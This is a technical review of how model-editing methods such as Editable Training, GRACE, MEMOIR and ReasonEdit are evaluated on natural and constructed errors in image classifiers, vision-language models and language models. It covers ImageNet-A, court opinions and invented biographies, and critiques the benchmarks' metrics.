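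Some of the fall in drawdown for Editable Training could come from a difference between networks. Test error before editing is 30.61% in the random-target results and 30.79% in the ImageNet-A results, so the two sets of results may use separately trained networks. This is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because drawdown fell by a similar proportion for the distilled network, which has the same error in both, 30.75%.

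A better explanation is that the right class for an ImageNet-A photograph usually started fairly near the top of the network's ranking, unlike a random label, so the editor didn't have to raise it as far. The average number of gradient steps fell from 2.63 to 2.19 for the distilled network and from 3.39 to 2.59 for Editable Training.

But the two experiments used different photographs as well as different target labels. A random-label edit on an ordinary photograph usually replaces a correct prediction, because the network labels about 70% of such photographs correctly, whereas an ImageNet-A edit replaces a wrong one. Assigning random labels to ImageNet-A photographs would have separated the effect of the target label from that of the photograph, but Sinitsin and colleagues do not report such a test.

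### Matching the targets without the photographs

The two additional versions of Editable Training give indirect evidence on this point. For one, Sinitsin and colleagues recorded how highly the network ranked the right class on ImageNet-A photographs. They then rehearsed edits on ordinary ImageNet training images, choosing target classes whose ranks had the same distribution. For example, if the right class ranked twelfth on 2% of the hard photographs, the target in 2% of the rehearsals would be whichever class the network ranked twelfth. For the other version, they rehearsed edits on 6,500 ImageNet-A photographs that were not among the 1,000 in the test, using the true labels as targets.

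Matching the ranks more than halved the drawdown, from 0.314% to 0.146%. Rehearsing on the real hard photographs gave 0.167%, which Sinitsin and colleagues found surprising. The last two results differ by about ten photographs in 50,000, and another training run might well reverse their order. Ordinary images with realistic targets therefore prepared the model for editing as well as real failures did, which suggests that the distribution of the targets mattered more than the images.

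Two caveats apply to that conclusion. The rank-matched version drew on the whole ImageNet training set of over a million images, while the other drew on 6,500, so each hard photograph may still have been more useful than each ordinary one. Matching the ranks also required measuring them on ImageNet-A first. The experiment supports collecting natural errors to learn what they look like, then constructing as many edits as training requires.

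The ranks also came from a filtered collection. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every photograph for which ResNet-50 gave the correct class a probability above 15%, so near misses are absent. Training a network on these ranks prepares it for bad mistakes, but a different distribution of ranks might work better for ordinary ones.

### Success and generalization

Edit success on ImageNet-A was 100% for all five versions, so this measure could not distinguish them. The editor keeps updating the network until it ranks the desired label first, which took between two and four steps on average. Almost all of these edits corrected a mistake, since the pre-trained network had classified so few of the photographs correctly.

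Generalization is harder to judge. For each of the 1,000 photographs, Sinitsin and colleagues found the most similar image in the test set, using the internal features of another classifier, InceptionV3. They edited the network on five altered copies of the photograph and counted how often it gave the new label to five altered copies of the similar image. The network rehearsed on random targets did so 86.7% of the time, and the rank-matched one 85.9%.

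These scores look high, but they rest on the assumption that the second image should have the new label. Sinitsin and colleagues chose that image for its similarity to the first as measured by InceptionV3, which may be misled by the same cues as other classifiers. The nearest neighbour of a dragonfly beside a yellow shovel might be a banana, and a network that labelled the banana "dragonfly" would score a success. Low drawdown does not rule this out, because one newly misclassified image in 50,000 would barely affect it. It would help to know how often the paired images showed the same kind of thing.

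*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used ImageNet-A to test a method that corrects many images in one change to a single layer. On SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, the method corrected every photograph in sets of 100, 200 and 400 whichever layer it changed, and every photograph in a set of 752 in seven layers out of ten. Drawdown in the best layer was always under 6%. This is far more than Editable Training's 0.314%, but it resulted from hundreds of corrections made together, on a different network. The paper gives no generalization score because generalization was hard to define for these photographs, which have no common feature that a repair could carry over to new ones.

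An experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues supports this conclusion. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 images it had misclassified, and saw no visible improvement on the other 1,500, where accuracy stayed below 2%. An editing method can correct the model's prediction on each of these photographs, and perhaps on close neighbours, without fixing the underlying weakness.

### A test set that newer models have outgrown

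ImageNet-A suited the ResNet-18 that Sinitsin and colleagues edited because that network is closely related to ResNet-50, the model used to filter the dataset's images. Later models differ more from ResNet-50 and are trained on much more data. Hendrycks and colleagues later measured 28.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A for DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches).

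Models that learn from captioned pictures scored much higher on ImageNet-A. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports 50.1% accuracy for a small version of one such model, CLIP, without training on ImageNet's labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the model's accuracy on the standard test from 68.35% to 81.3% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A to 36.6%. So the number of photographs left to correct can depend on how a model was fine-tuned, as well as on how good it is.

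By April 2025, the collection was no longer hard for the best models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% accuracy for its largest model and 90.5% for a competitor, SigLIP 2, both without training on ImageNet's labels. The Perception Encoder model scored lower on the standard ImageNet test, at 85.4%, partly because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues had picked for being easy to tell apart.

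An old set of hard inputs can make an editing method look more precise than it is, because a model may already classify many of them correctly. If the 1,000-edit test were repeated on that model without first checking its answers, the target label of about 926 edits would be one the model already gave. The editor would take no steps on those edits and cause no drawdown, so the average drawdown over all 1,000 would be roughly a thirteenth of that from a real correction.

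Keeping only the failures solves that problem but leaves about 555 photographs, which may be unusual. *ImageNet-Hard* found that the few hundred ordinary ImageNet images that no model labels correctly at any zoom setting are mostly ill-posed or rare. If the remaining ImageNet-A photographs are similar, some edits would teach the model doubtful labels.

The same project built a new dataset from seven existing ones, keeping images that a larger CLIP model misclassified at all 324 zoom settings. Leading classifiers with 224-by-224-pixel inputs scored below 19% on it. Like ImageNet-A, this set was filtered against one model, so it will presumably also become easier for newer models. Testers can avoid a fixed set by searching for photographs on which two current models disagree, as Yang, Huang and colleagues did to find errors in vision transformers.

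## Vision transformers edited on found and on generated images

Generalization was hard to judge on ImageNet-A because the errors on its photographs have no common cause that a single edit could fix. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) instead chose errors with a known cause, such as a classifier's failure to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They tested their method on both real and artificially restyled photographs, so we can check whether the two kinds of test give similar results.

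### Real snow and painted snow

The method needs one pair of images. In the snow experiment, the pair was an ordinary photograph of a police van on a road and a copy in which Santurkar and colleagues had replaced the road with a snow texture. Like ROME, which came later, the method treats a layer's weights W as a table of keys and values. The keys are the activations that enter the layer where the copy shows snow, and the values are the activations that leave it where the original shows road. The edit changes W to

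W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ,

where d is the main direction of the snow keys and C summarises the keys for other image content. The method fits the vector Λ so that snow going into the layer produces what road used to produce. It never uses the label "police van", so the change can apply to any vehicle.

To test on real photographs, Santurkar and colleagues searched Flickr for seven classes, including fire trucks and school buses, in snow. They found about 20 suitable photographs per class, but only nine of traffic lights. One edit lowered the error rate of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, on several of these classes, whereas fine-tuning on the same altered image did not help. The edit did little harm to accuracy on other snowy pictures. On the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly.

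They automated the constructed test. One model marked the pixels that belonged to a road, a wheel or some grass, and another repainted them in one of eight styles, such as snow, graffiti or wood. The score counts only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly before the repainting:

errors corrected = (N_before − N_after) / N_before,

where N is the number of repainted photographs that the classifier gets wrong before or after the edit. With three example pairs from one class, editing often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class that supplied the examples, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed.

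The same method therefore did better on both the real and the repainted photographs. Santurkar and colleagues used the repainted tests to choose the layer and step size for the real cases, because they had too few real photographs to set any aside for tuning. They report that tuning on the real photographs would have given similar results.

The results of a third experiment agreed less well. CLIP labels a teapot as an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on the teapot. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects with such labels, so these inputs are constructed even though they are real photographs. Editing the model to treat the word as a blank patch corrected every error. Fine-tuning several layers corrected most of them, which it had not done in the repainted tests, but it also made the model associate the word "iPod" with teapots and lowered its accuracy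 on pictures of real iPods.

This supports the use of constructed tests, though it rests on roughly 130 snow photographs, six objects and a comparison only with fine-tuning. The repainted photographs have an advantage over the real ones because each has an original that the classifier got right. A real photograph of a fire truck in snow has no matching photograph without snow, so the classifier may be wrong for some other reason, such as an odd camera angle.

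### Photographs on which two classifiers disagree

For *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang and colleagues built a much larger test. They wanted to edit ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and needed photographs that it got wrong. Checking photographs one by one is slow because most of the labels are right. They therefore gathered a large pool of unlabelled Flickr photographs and ran two classifiers on it. One was the model they wanted to edit, f, and the other was a stronger model, f′, which had the same architecture but had started from CLIP's training. At each step, the search picks the remaining photograph x that maximises

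d(f(x), f′(x)),

where d is the number of links between the two predicted labels in WordNet, a database that connects words by meaning. When the two classifiers disagree, the weaker one is probably wrong. The stronger model's answer then serves as a suggested label, which two of the researchers checked.

The search produced 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, each defined by one confusion. The volleyball-for-basketball group has 123. The largest group has 410 photographs of jeeps that the model labelled as half-tracks (military vehicles with wheels in front and tracks behind), and the smallest has 49 of umbrellas that it labelled "restaurant".

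Some of these errors are debatable because both the correct label and the model's prediction could fit the photograph. The model predicted "plate" for "cheeseburger" in one group, "grocery store" for "banana" in another, and "lakeside" for "fountain" in a third. Together with the umbrellas, these groups hold 412 photographs, over a sixth of the set. Editing the model on one of these photographs may teach it which object the labeller had in mind, which is a different task from correcting a misidentified ball.

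The search also misses any error that both classifiers make, and some of the errors it finds are specific to the model being tested. When Yang and colleagues moved on to ViT-S/16, a smaller vision transformer, they kept only the images that it also misclassified, which left 65% of the photographs.

It left all of the generated images, which form the other part of the test. These are 860 pictures in the style of oil paintings, covering 22 classes such as stingrays and syringes, and 1,092 pictures of objects under stage lighting, covering 32 classes such as pianos and cabbages. Each picture's label came from its prompt, and two of the researchers checked these labels too.

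### How the test scores an edit

Each edit starts from the original model and uses one image x′, producing parameters θ(x′). Yang and colleagues compute three rates.

- Success rate: the usual edit success, which requires f(x′; θ(x′)) = y′ for an edited image x′ with label y′.
- Generalization rate of a group S: the share of ordered pairs of different images x′ and x in S for which f(x; θ(x′)) = y, or

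GR(S) = 1/(|S|(|S| − 1)) · Σ 1[f(x; θ(x′)) = y].

- Locality rate: the share of pairs of an edited image x′ and an unrelated image x for which f(x; θ(x′)) = y, or

LR = 1/(|D_r||D_l|) · Σ 1[f(x; θ(x′)) = y],

where D_r holds the edited images and D_l the unrelated ones. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the volleyball group, the generalization rate covers 123 edits with 122 checks each, or 15,006 checks. The overall figure is the mean over groups, so the 49 umbrella photographs count as much as the 410 jeeps.

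The generalization rate measures different things on the two kinds of image. Every photograph in the volleyball group has the same correct label, so an edit that makes the model more likely to predict "volleyball" will score well. The oil paintings share only a style. After an edit on a painted stingray, the model must label a painted syringe "syringe", and a bias toward "stingray" won't help. If the 22 classes are about equally large, only about 4% of the other paintings show the same class as the edited one. A method that generalizes on the photographs but not on the generated images may therefore be failing because the task is harder rather than because the images are generated.

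Sinitsin and colleagues had measured drawdown on the standard ImageNet test photographs. Yang and colleagues rejected these for their unrelated images because most are too easy to reveal some of the damage an edit can do. If an edit moves five percentage points of probability from "teapot" to "vase" on every picture, a picture the model rated 95% teapot keeps its label, but one it rated 48% teapot and 46% vase is relabeled a vase.

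The locality set contains 2,071 borderline images, on which the unedited ViT-B/16 was close to changing its answer. They come from ImageNet's standard test photographs and two other collections, ImageNet-R (which includes art) and ImageNet-Sketch. Locality rates on this set should be lower than on ordinary photographs and show differences between editing methods more clearly, but they don't estimate how often an edit would disturb a deployed model. Including art also makes it harder to separate related from unrelated images, since an edit that helps the model classify oil paintings might properly change its answer on some of the art.

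### Learning which weights to change

Yang and colleagues' own method fine-tunes the model on the one failed image but changes only a small part of it. The update is

θ′ = θ + m ⊙ Δθ,

where Δθ is the change that gradient descent would make, m is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. A weight changes only where the mask is 1. A second network, the hypernetwork, looks at the model's internal features for the failed image and produces a mask for that image.

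Training the hypernetwork on real mistakes would require a great many of them, so Yang and colleagues constructed practice cases with a technique called CutMix. They pasted a patch from an unrelated picture onto a photograph, which shifts the model's predictions, and set the edit the task of restoring the predictions for the clean photograph. Each practice edit takes five gradient steps on the masked weights. The training procedure then adjusts the hypernetwork to minimise

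ℓ(x, y; θ₅) + λ‖m‖₀,

where x is the patched photograph, y stands for the predictions on the clean one, and ℓ measures how far the model still is from y after the five steps. The term ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask, so the hypernetwork learns to repair the prediction while changing few weights. No other images enter the objective to protect locality. Training took about nine hours on one graphics card.

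For a real edit, the correct label replaces y, and a threshold ρ determines which mask entries become 1. A higher threshold changes fewer weights, which improves locality but reduces generalization. Yang and colleagues tried settings that changed between 0.83% and 12.4% of the model's parameters. Each method with an adjustable setting like this therefore has a curve of generalization against locality.

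They limited the mask to the feed-forward layers in blocks 8 to 10 of the model's 12. They chose these layers by fine-tuning different sets of three consecutive blocks on 100 photographs of volleyballs mistaken for basketballs, which probably overlap with the 123 photographs in the test. Plain fine-tuning used the same blocks, but KE and MEND edited the last three and ROME only the last. Part of any advantage over these three editors may therefore come from a better choice of layers.

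### Results on photographs and on generated images

Most methods corrected the edited image nearly 100% of the time, so edit success barely distinguished them, as on ImageNet-A. They differed in generalization and locality.

| Method | Main weakness or strength |
|---|---|
| KE and MEND | Low locality on the photographs, poor generalization on the generated images |
| ROME | Limited generalization |
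| LoRA | Good locality, little generalization |
| T-Patcher, which adds one neuron | Generalization varies widely from one edited image to another |
| Learned mask | Best trade-off between generalization and locality |

The learned mask performed best on both photographs and generated images, and again on ViT-S/16. KE and MEND, however, showed different failures on the two kinds of images. Both failures could occur because the edited model gives the new label too freely. It would then relabel borderline pictures, which lowers locality, and mislabel most other oil paintings, which need different labels. The editors' training may contribute to this. Yang and colleagues trained them on ImageNet photographs with target labels drawn at random from the model's top-ranked classes, so the training never included groups of related mistakes.

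The learned mask was also trained only on constructed cases, yet it worked on natural errors. Training on patched photographs worked about as well as training on adversarial changes made with PGD, which is slower. This fits the finding on ImageNet-A that suitable constructed edits could prepare a classifier for real ones.

Some of the mask's benefit comes simply from changing fewer weights. Random masks of the same size gave results much like those of fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the change, and they were clearly worse than the learned masks only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the parameters. In that range, the choice of weights seems to matter. At the sparsest setting, the masks for two photographs from the same confusion group overlapped heavily, much more than those for photographs from different groups. Averaging the masks from two or three photographs in a group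 improved the results further.

A later method casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' choice of layers. In their search, they found that fine-tuning attention layers, which let the patches of an image exchange information, damaged locality. But *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2025) reports that attention influences a vision transformer's predictions more than the feed-forward layers do. Its method finds the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) most responsible for an error and removes the corresponding features. The paper reports better generalization and locality than earlier editors on several real-world datasets and editing benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, since retraining whole attention layers is a much less targeted change than suppressing a few heads.

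### Real questions about pictures, with generated neighbours

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. To evaluate edits to these models, researchers often combine natural errors with constructed tests of generalization. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* with a test called E-VQA. They collected questions that the model BLIP-2 had answered poorly about photographs, using 6,346 to train editors and 2,093 to test them. To test generalization, they used a language model to reword each question and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw a new picture from the photograph's caption.

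A caption may leave out the detail the question is about. If someone asks how many skyscrapers a photograph shows and the caption mentions only a city skyline, the generated picture may show a different number. The test would then count a wrong answer from the edited model as correct. *MME-Survey* (2024) also warns that synthetic images may not fully reflect how an edited model performs in the real world.

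Cheng and colleagues found that MEND's edits to BLIP-2 succeeded 99.4% of the time when they changed the language part of the model, but 65.2% of the time when they changed the part that processes images. In response, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, introduced an editor that adjusts the image features inside the language part, concentrating on the regions that matter to the question. They tested it on E-VQA with BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. E-VQA's questions were chosen because BLIP-2 answered them poorly. The other two models may not get them wrong, so a tester who wants only errors has to filter the questions again for each model.

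*ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) checked four models separately and edited each one only on questions for which it had chosen a wrong answer out of four. The questions came from FVQA and A-OKVQA, two sets that require some reasoning. LLaVA-1.5 made 811 such errors on FVQA and 7,197 on A-OKVQA. One question asks what the stick on a woman's shoulder is made of, and the answer is bamboo. People had also written down the reasoning, for instance that the stick looks firm but flexible, as bamboo is.

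ReasonEdit stores the answer and each sentence of the human reasoning, indexed by features of the picture and the text. When a later question is close enough to a stored entry, ReasonEdit adds the stored sentences to the prompt without changing the model's weights. To test generalization, Qiu and colleagues generated four new pictures per caption with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They appended the human reasoning to the caption so that the pictures would show the relevant details. A vision-language model then checked each picture, and they discarded those that still failed after three attempts.

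BalancEdit edits vision-language models by making local changes to their weights. The results for LLaVA-1.5 include a row for the unedited model, which is needed to interpret the other rows.

| Editor | Edit success, FVQA | Generated pictures, FVQA | Generated pictures, A-OKVQA | Locality, FVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 52% | 10% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 83% | 69% | 53% | 53% |
| MEND | 52% | 45% | 59% | 40% |
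| BalancEdit | 83% | 53% | 28% | 49% |
| IKE | 87% | 86% | 95% | 59% |
| GRACE | 98% | 92% | 89% | 99% |
| ReasonEdit | 100% | 95% | 98% | 91% |

On FVQA, the unedited model got every original photograph wrong but about half of the generated versions right. The other three models did much the same, at 47% to 52%. The generated pictures were often easier, so a correct answer on one doesn't show that the edit generalized. BalancEdit improved on the unedited model by only one point on FVQA, where it scored 53%, but by 18 points on A-OKVQA, where it scored 28%. MEND scored lower on FVQA's generated pictures than the unedited model did.

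MEND's edit success here is also far below the 99.4% on E-VQA. The model, the scoring and the editing set-up differ as well as the questions, so the harder questions alone may not explain the gap.

The generated pictures may also favour ReasonEdit, because their prompts included the sentences that it stores. This matters little for the scores in the table, where GRACE comes within three points of ReasonEdit on FVQA without storing any reasoning. It could matter more in another test, for which Qiu and colleagues generated new scenes around the facts that a model had failed to recognise in the photograph. With LLaVA-1.5 on FVQA, ReasonEdit scored 97% on these scenes, compared with 54% for GRACE, 87% for IKE and 45% for the unedited model. New photographs that happened to pose the same difficulty would be a more independent check, but they would be hard to find.

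Generalization scores of this kind have another weakness, which using real photographs would not fix. The question and the correct answer stay the same while the picture changes, so a model could pass by ignoring the picture and answering from the question alone. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) found that MEND edits made a model rely less on the image and more on the text. Qiu and colleagues partly guard against this weakness by including questions worded like the edited one in their locality test. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) uses a more direct check. For each edit, it generates a picture, alters it towards each of several possible answers, and measures whether the edited model's answer changes to match.

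## Correcting errors as they arrive: court cases and invented biographies

Most of the tests on photographs restored the original model before each new edit. A deployed model would keep its earlier corrections, and its errors would be found one at a time. Hartvigsen and colleagues designed GRACE for that situation. Inputs arrive in a stream, and each time the model gets one wrong, GRACE receives the input and the right answer and has to correct the model immediately. It gets no paraphrases, practice edits or training data, which are often expensive or impossible to obtain. Besides ZsRE, the researchers tested it on two new sets of errors, one involving US Supreme Court cases and the other involving biographies written by a language model.

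### How GRACE stores a correction

GRACE keeps its saved activations, replacement values and radii in a list attached to one layer of the network. When an activation h reaches that layer, GRACE finds the nearest saved activation, or key, kᵢ, with its value vᵢ and radius εᵢ, and passes on

vᵢ if d(h, kᵢ) < εᵢ, and f(h) otherwise,

where d is ordinary (Euclidean) distance and f(h) is the layer's usual output.

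To correct an error, GRACE saves the activation h as a new key and pairs it with a random value. It then adjusts the value by gradient descent, usually for 100 steps, so that the later layers turn it into the right answer. The user chooses the new entry's radius, ε₀. A larger ε₀ makes each correction apply to more inputs, including some it should leave alone.

If the new activation lies close to an existing key, the regions around them could overlap. GRACE therefore measures the distance d to the nearest key, whose radius is ε, and follows these rules:

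- If d is greater than ε + ε₀, GRACE adds a new entry.
- If d is smaller and the nearest key has the same label, GRACE expands that key's radius to ε + ε₀ and adds nothing.
- If d is smaller and the labels differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to d/2, so that the two regions touch without overlapping.

Suppose ε₀ is 1 and activations are points on a line. A court opinion at 0 should have the label "civil rights", so GRACE adds a key there with radius 1. A second misclassified opinion at 1.6 needs the same label, so GRACE expands the radius to 2. A third at 1.2 should be labeled "privacy", but it lies inside the civil rights region, so GRACE splits the region and gives both keys a radius of 0.6. The second opinion is 0.4 from the privacy key, which is within that key's radius, so the model will now label it "privacy". Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, but a split can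 undo an earlier edit in the same way.

A language model has a separate activation for every token. When editing a text generator, GRACE replaces only the activation of the prompt's last token.

### Court opinions with changing labels

Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) collected 9,262 Supreme Court opinions for *FairLex*, a study of whether legal classifiers work equally well for different groups. Each opinion has one of 14 topic labels, such as criminal procedure or federal taxation. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained the text classifier BERT on about 7,400 opinions from 1946 to 1982 and edited it on the 931 most recent ones. Before editing, BERT labelled only 55% of these correctly, which the researchers attribute to changes over the decades in the rules for assigning topics.

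The reported dates of the 931 opinions differ. Hartvigsen and colleagues give 1991–2009 in their text and 1992–2009 in a table, while Chalkidis and colleagues give 1991–2016 for a test set of the same size. The last range is probably right, since Chalkidis and colleagues assembled the data.

Hartvigsen and colleagues created some of BERT's errors on these natural inputs by changing the labels of the training opinions. They relabelled First Amendment and due process cases as civil rights, and union cases as economic activity, which left 11 topics. The later opinions kept their original labels, so BERT had no training examples for three of the topics and was almost bound to mislabel later cases about them. Hartvigsen and colleagues do not report how many errors arose this way, so it is unclear how much of the 45% error rate is natural.

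BERT's accuracy before the shift is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 99% on the training opinions in one place and 99% on 914 opinions from 1982–1991 in another. If those 914 also kept their original labels, 99% is hard to explain, because BERT should have misclassified the First Amendment, due process and union cases among them.

### Biographies by one model, edits to another

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, to test methods of detecting false statements. Annotators judged all 1,908 sentences and marked 761 as wholly invented, 631 as partly wrong and 516 as accurate.

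Hartvigsen and colleagues turned the 1,392 false sentences into edits. They describe these sentences as highly inaccurate, although 631 of them were only partly wrong. For each edit, the prompt is GPT-3's text up to the false sentence, and the target is the sentence at the same position in the real Wikipedia article.

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Scottish goalkeeper Bill Brown. GPT-3 wrote that he was best known for his time at Celtic. That sentence stays in the prompt, and the edit teaches the model to continue with a sentence from Wikipedia about how he began his career at Dundee. Because the sentences are matched only by position, the true sentence may not address the same point as the false one it replaces.

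The score is perplexity, which measures how unexpected the model finds the true sentence:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | prompt, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where w₁ to wₙ are the sentence's tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1.

GPT-3's weights were not public, so Hartvigsen and colleagues edited the smaller GPT2-XL instead. GPT2-XL assigned low probability to all the sentences, including the accurate ones, so they first fine-tuned it on the accurate sentences, mixed with 200 sentences of web text. Its perplexity was then 8.7 on the accurate sentences and 132.7 on the targets of the edits. They took this gap as a sign that the model needed editing, but much of it probably arose because GPT2-XL had just been trained on the accurate sentences and not on the targets.

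High perplexity also doesn't show that a model is wrong. Many true sentences could follow the opening of a biography, and even a model with accurate information might assign a low probability to the one in Wikipedia. Hartvigsen and colleagues do not report whether GPT2-XL would have written GPT-3's false sentences, or even assigned them a higher probability than the true ones. They call these false sentences "authentic mistakes", which is accurate for GPT-3 but unconfirmed for GPT2-XL, the model they edited.

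Results from Manakul and colleagues suggest that one model's errors are a poor guide to another's. They tried to detect GPT-3's false sentences from token probabilities, since a model tends to be less certain when it invents something. GPT-3's own average probabilities scored 83.2 on a standard measure of detection, where guessing would score 73.0. LLaMA-30B's probabilities scored only 75.4, and those of two other models did little better than guessing. But a measure of how widely LLaMA spread its predictions scored 80.8, so the two models' uncertainty overlaps to some extent.

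### Results on the three tasks

Hartvigsen and colleagues compared GRACE with several other methods, including Defer and three kinds of fine-tuning. The first kind is plain fine-tuning, the second penalizes changes to weights that mattered in earlier training (EWC), and the third periodically retrains the model on all past edits. Defer trains one small network to decide when to override a layer and another to supply the replacement.

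The table gives scores after the last edit. "Old" is performance on the model's original task, and "edits" is performance on the inputs it was edited on. ZsRE is scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer, and the court cases are scored by accuracy. Higher is better for both. The biographies are scored by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Method | ZsRE, old | ZsRE, edits | Court, old | Court, edits | Biographies, old | Biographies, edits |
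|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.55 (all 931) | 16.0 | 132.7 |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1,449 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1,486 | 29.2 |
| Fine-tuning with retraining | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2,394 | 35.3 |
| Defer | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 8,184 | 133.3 |
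| MEND | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1,370 | 1,755 |
| ROME | – | – | – | – | 30.3 | 103.8 |

GRACE has the best average of the two scores on both ZsRE and the court cases, and MEND has the worst in the table. The ranking of the three kinds of fine-tuning reverses between the two datasets. Plain fine-tuning is the best of them on ZsRE and the worst on the court cases, where retraining on past edits does best. On the biographies, plain fine-tuning is again the best of the three on both measures.

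Something other than natural inputs probably explains the reversal. Old and new court opinions belong to the same task, so retraining on new ones may also help with old ones. On ZsRE, the old questions come from a different dataset, and repeated training on ZsRE's templates could easily make the model's answers to them worse. The model and the scoring also differ between the two tasks.

MEND's low scores are weak evidence of its usual performance, because Hartvigsen and colleagues gave it no sample edits to learn from beforehand and trained it only as errors arrived. ROME runs only on GPT-style models, so they tested it only on the biographies. ROME was designed to change one fact about a subject, whereas these edits require a whole sentence.

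The court test's scores leave out the number of edits each method made. An editor acts only when the current model mislabels an opinion, so corrections that generalize should reduce that number. The unedited BERT would get about 420 of the 931 opinions wrong. GRACE made 381 edits, so its earlier corrections prevented about 40 errors on balance. Plain fine-tuning made 415 edits, and MEND made 672 because it damaged the classifier.

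GRACE also lost more of its old performance here than on ZsRE, falling from 99% to 81%. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the older opinions were labeled under older rules. If an edit taught BERT the new rules, applying them to an old case could count as damage.

GRACE needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits on the biographies, almost one for each, because nearly every target is a different sentence. It needed only 137 keys for 1,000 edits on ZsRE, but those edits were 200 questions in five wordings each. GRACE's perplexity of 7.1 on the biographies is far below 132.7, but it still means a typical probability of only 14% per token. The edited model would probably not generate many of the true sentences in full on its own.

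### Later tests on the biographies

Newer models assign the true sentences higher probability, even without editing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, measured a perplexity of 27.4 for LLaMA-2-7B and 19.4 for Mistral-7B. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, report that LLaMA-2-7B was 61% accurate on the biography set before any edit. This figure presumably counts matching tokens, since no model would reproduce 61% of the sentences exactly. Either way, a high score after editing partly reflects what the model could do before editing.

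In *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2024) instead trained Llama-2 on the biography data first, as Hartvigsen and colleagues had done with GPT2-XL. They then used only the first 200 edits with Llama-2.

Comparing results with the score before editing also shows when editing does harm. After 600 edits to LLaMA-2, Wang, Li and colleagues measured a perplexity of 104.9 for ROME and 107.6 for MEMIT, about four times that of the unedited model, so both methods had made the true sentences less likely.

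MEMOIR, the editor that Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues introduced, tries to stop new edits from overwriting old ones. It adds a second weight matrix, W_m, to one layer, whose output becomes

W₀a + W_m(m ⊙ a),

where W₀ is the original matrix, a is the activation entering it, and m is a mask of zeros and ones. W_m starts at zero, so the layer initially behaves as before. In LLaMA-3, the mask selects 4,096 of the activation's 14,336 entries. To choose them, MEMOIR averages the activation over the prompt's tokens, subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, and finds the largest entries. It then shuffles their positions in a fixed way, which moves the changes away from the most influential entries. Each edit trains only the columns of W_m that its mask selects.

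MEMOIR stores the mask for every edit. When a new prompt arrives, MEMOIR finds the stored mask that shares the most positions with the prompt's mask. If they share at least 40%, it applies the stored mask, and otherwise it switches W_m off. Two random masks would share about 29%. Paraphrases tend to produce similar masks, so corrections carry over to them more often than with GRACE. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3, MEMOIR scored 85% on paraphrases and GRACE scored 37%.

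The next table compares the biographies with ZsRE. The ZsRE score is the average of edit success, generalization and locality. AlphaEdit is a method related to MEMIT that restricts each change to disturb existing knowledge as little as possible.

| Editor | Biographies, LLaMA-3 (perplexity, 600 edits) | Biographies, Mistral (perplexity, 600 edits) | ZsRE, LLaMA-3 (average, 1,000 edits) | ZsRE, Mistral (average, 1,000 edits) |
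|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| WISE | 3.20 | 5.21 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Defer | 68.5 | 32.2 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GRACE | 77.3 | 9.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| AlphaEdit | 8,490 | 170 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| ROME | 40,700 | 241 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MEMIT | 2,950,000 | 132 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

MEMOIR ranks first on both ZsRE and the biographies, but the order of the other methods changes. On LLaMA-3, GRACE is second on ZsRE and fourth on the biographies, and its rank varies even more in later tests with other scoring. AlphaEdit does fairly well on ZsRE but very badly on the biographies. The results don't include the perplexity of the unedited LLaMA-3, so it is unclear whether GRACE's 77.3 is an improvement. The Mistral comparison is also less independent than it looks, because Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues took most of the other methods' results from the WISE paper.

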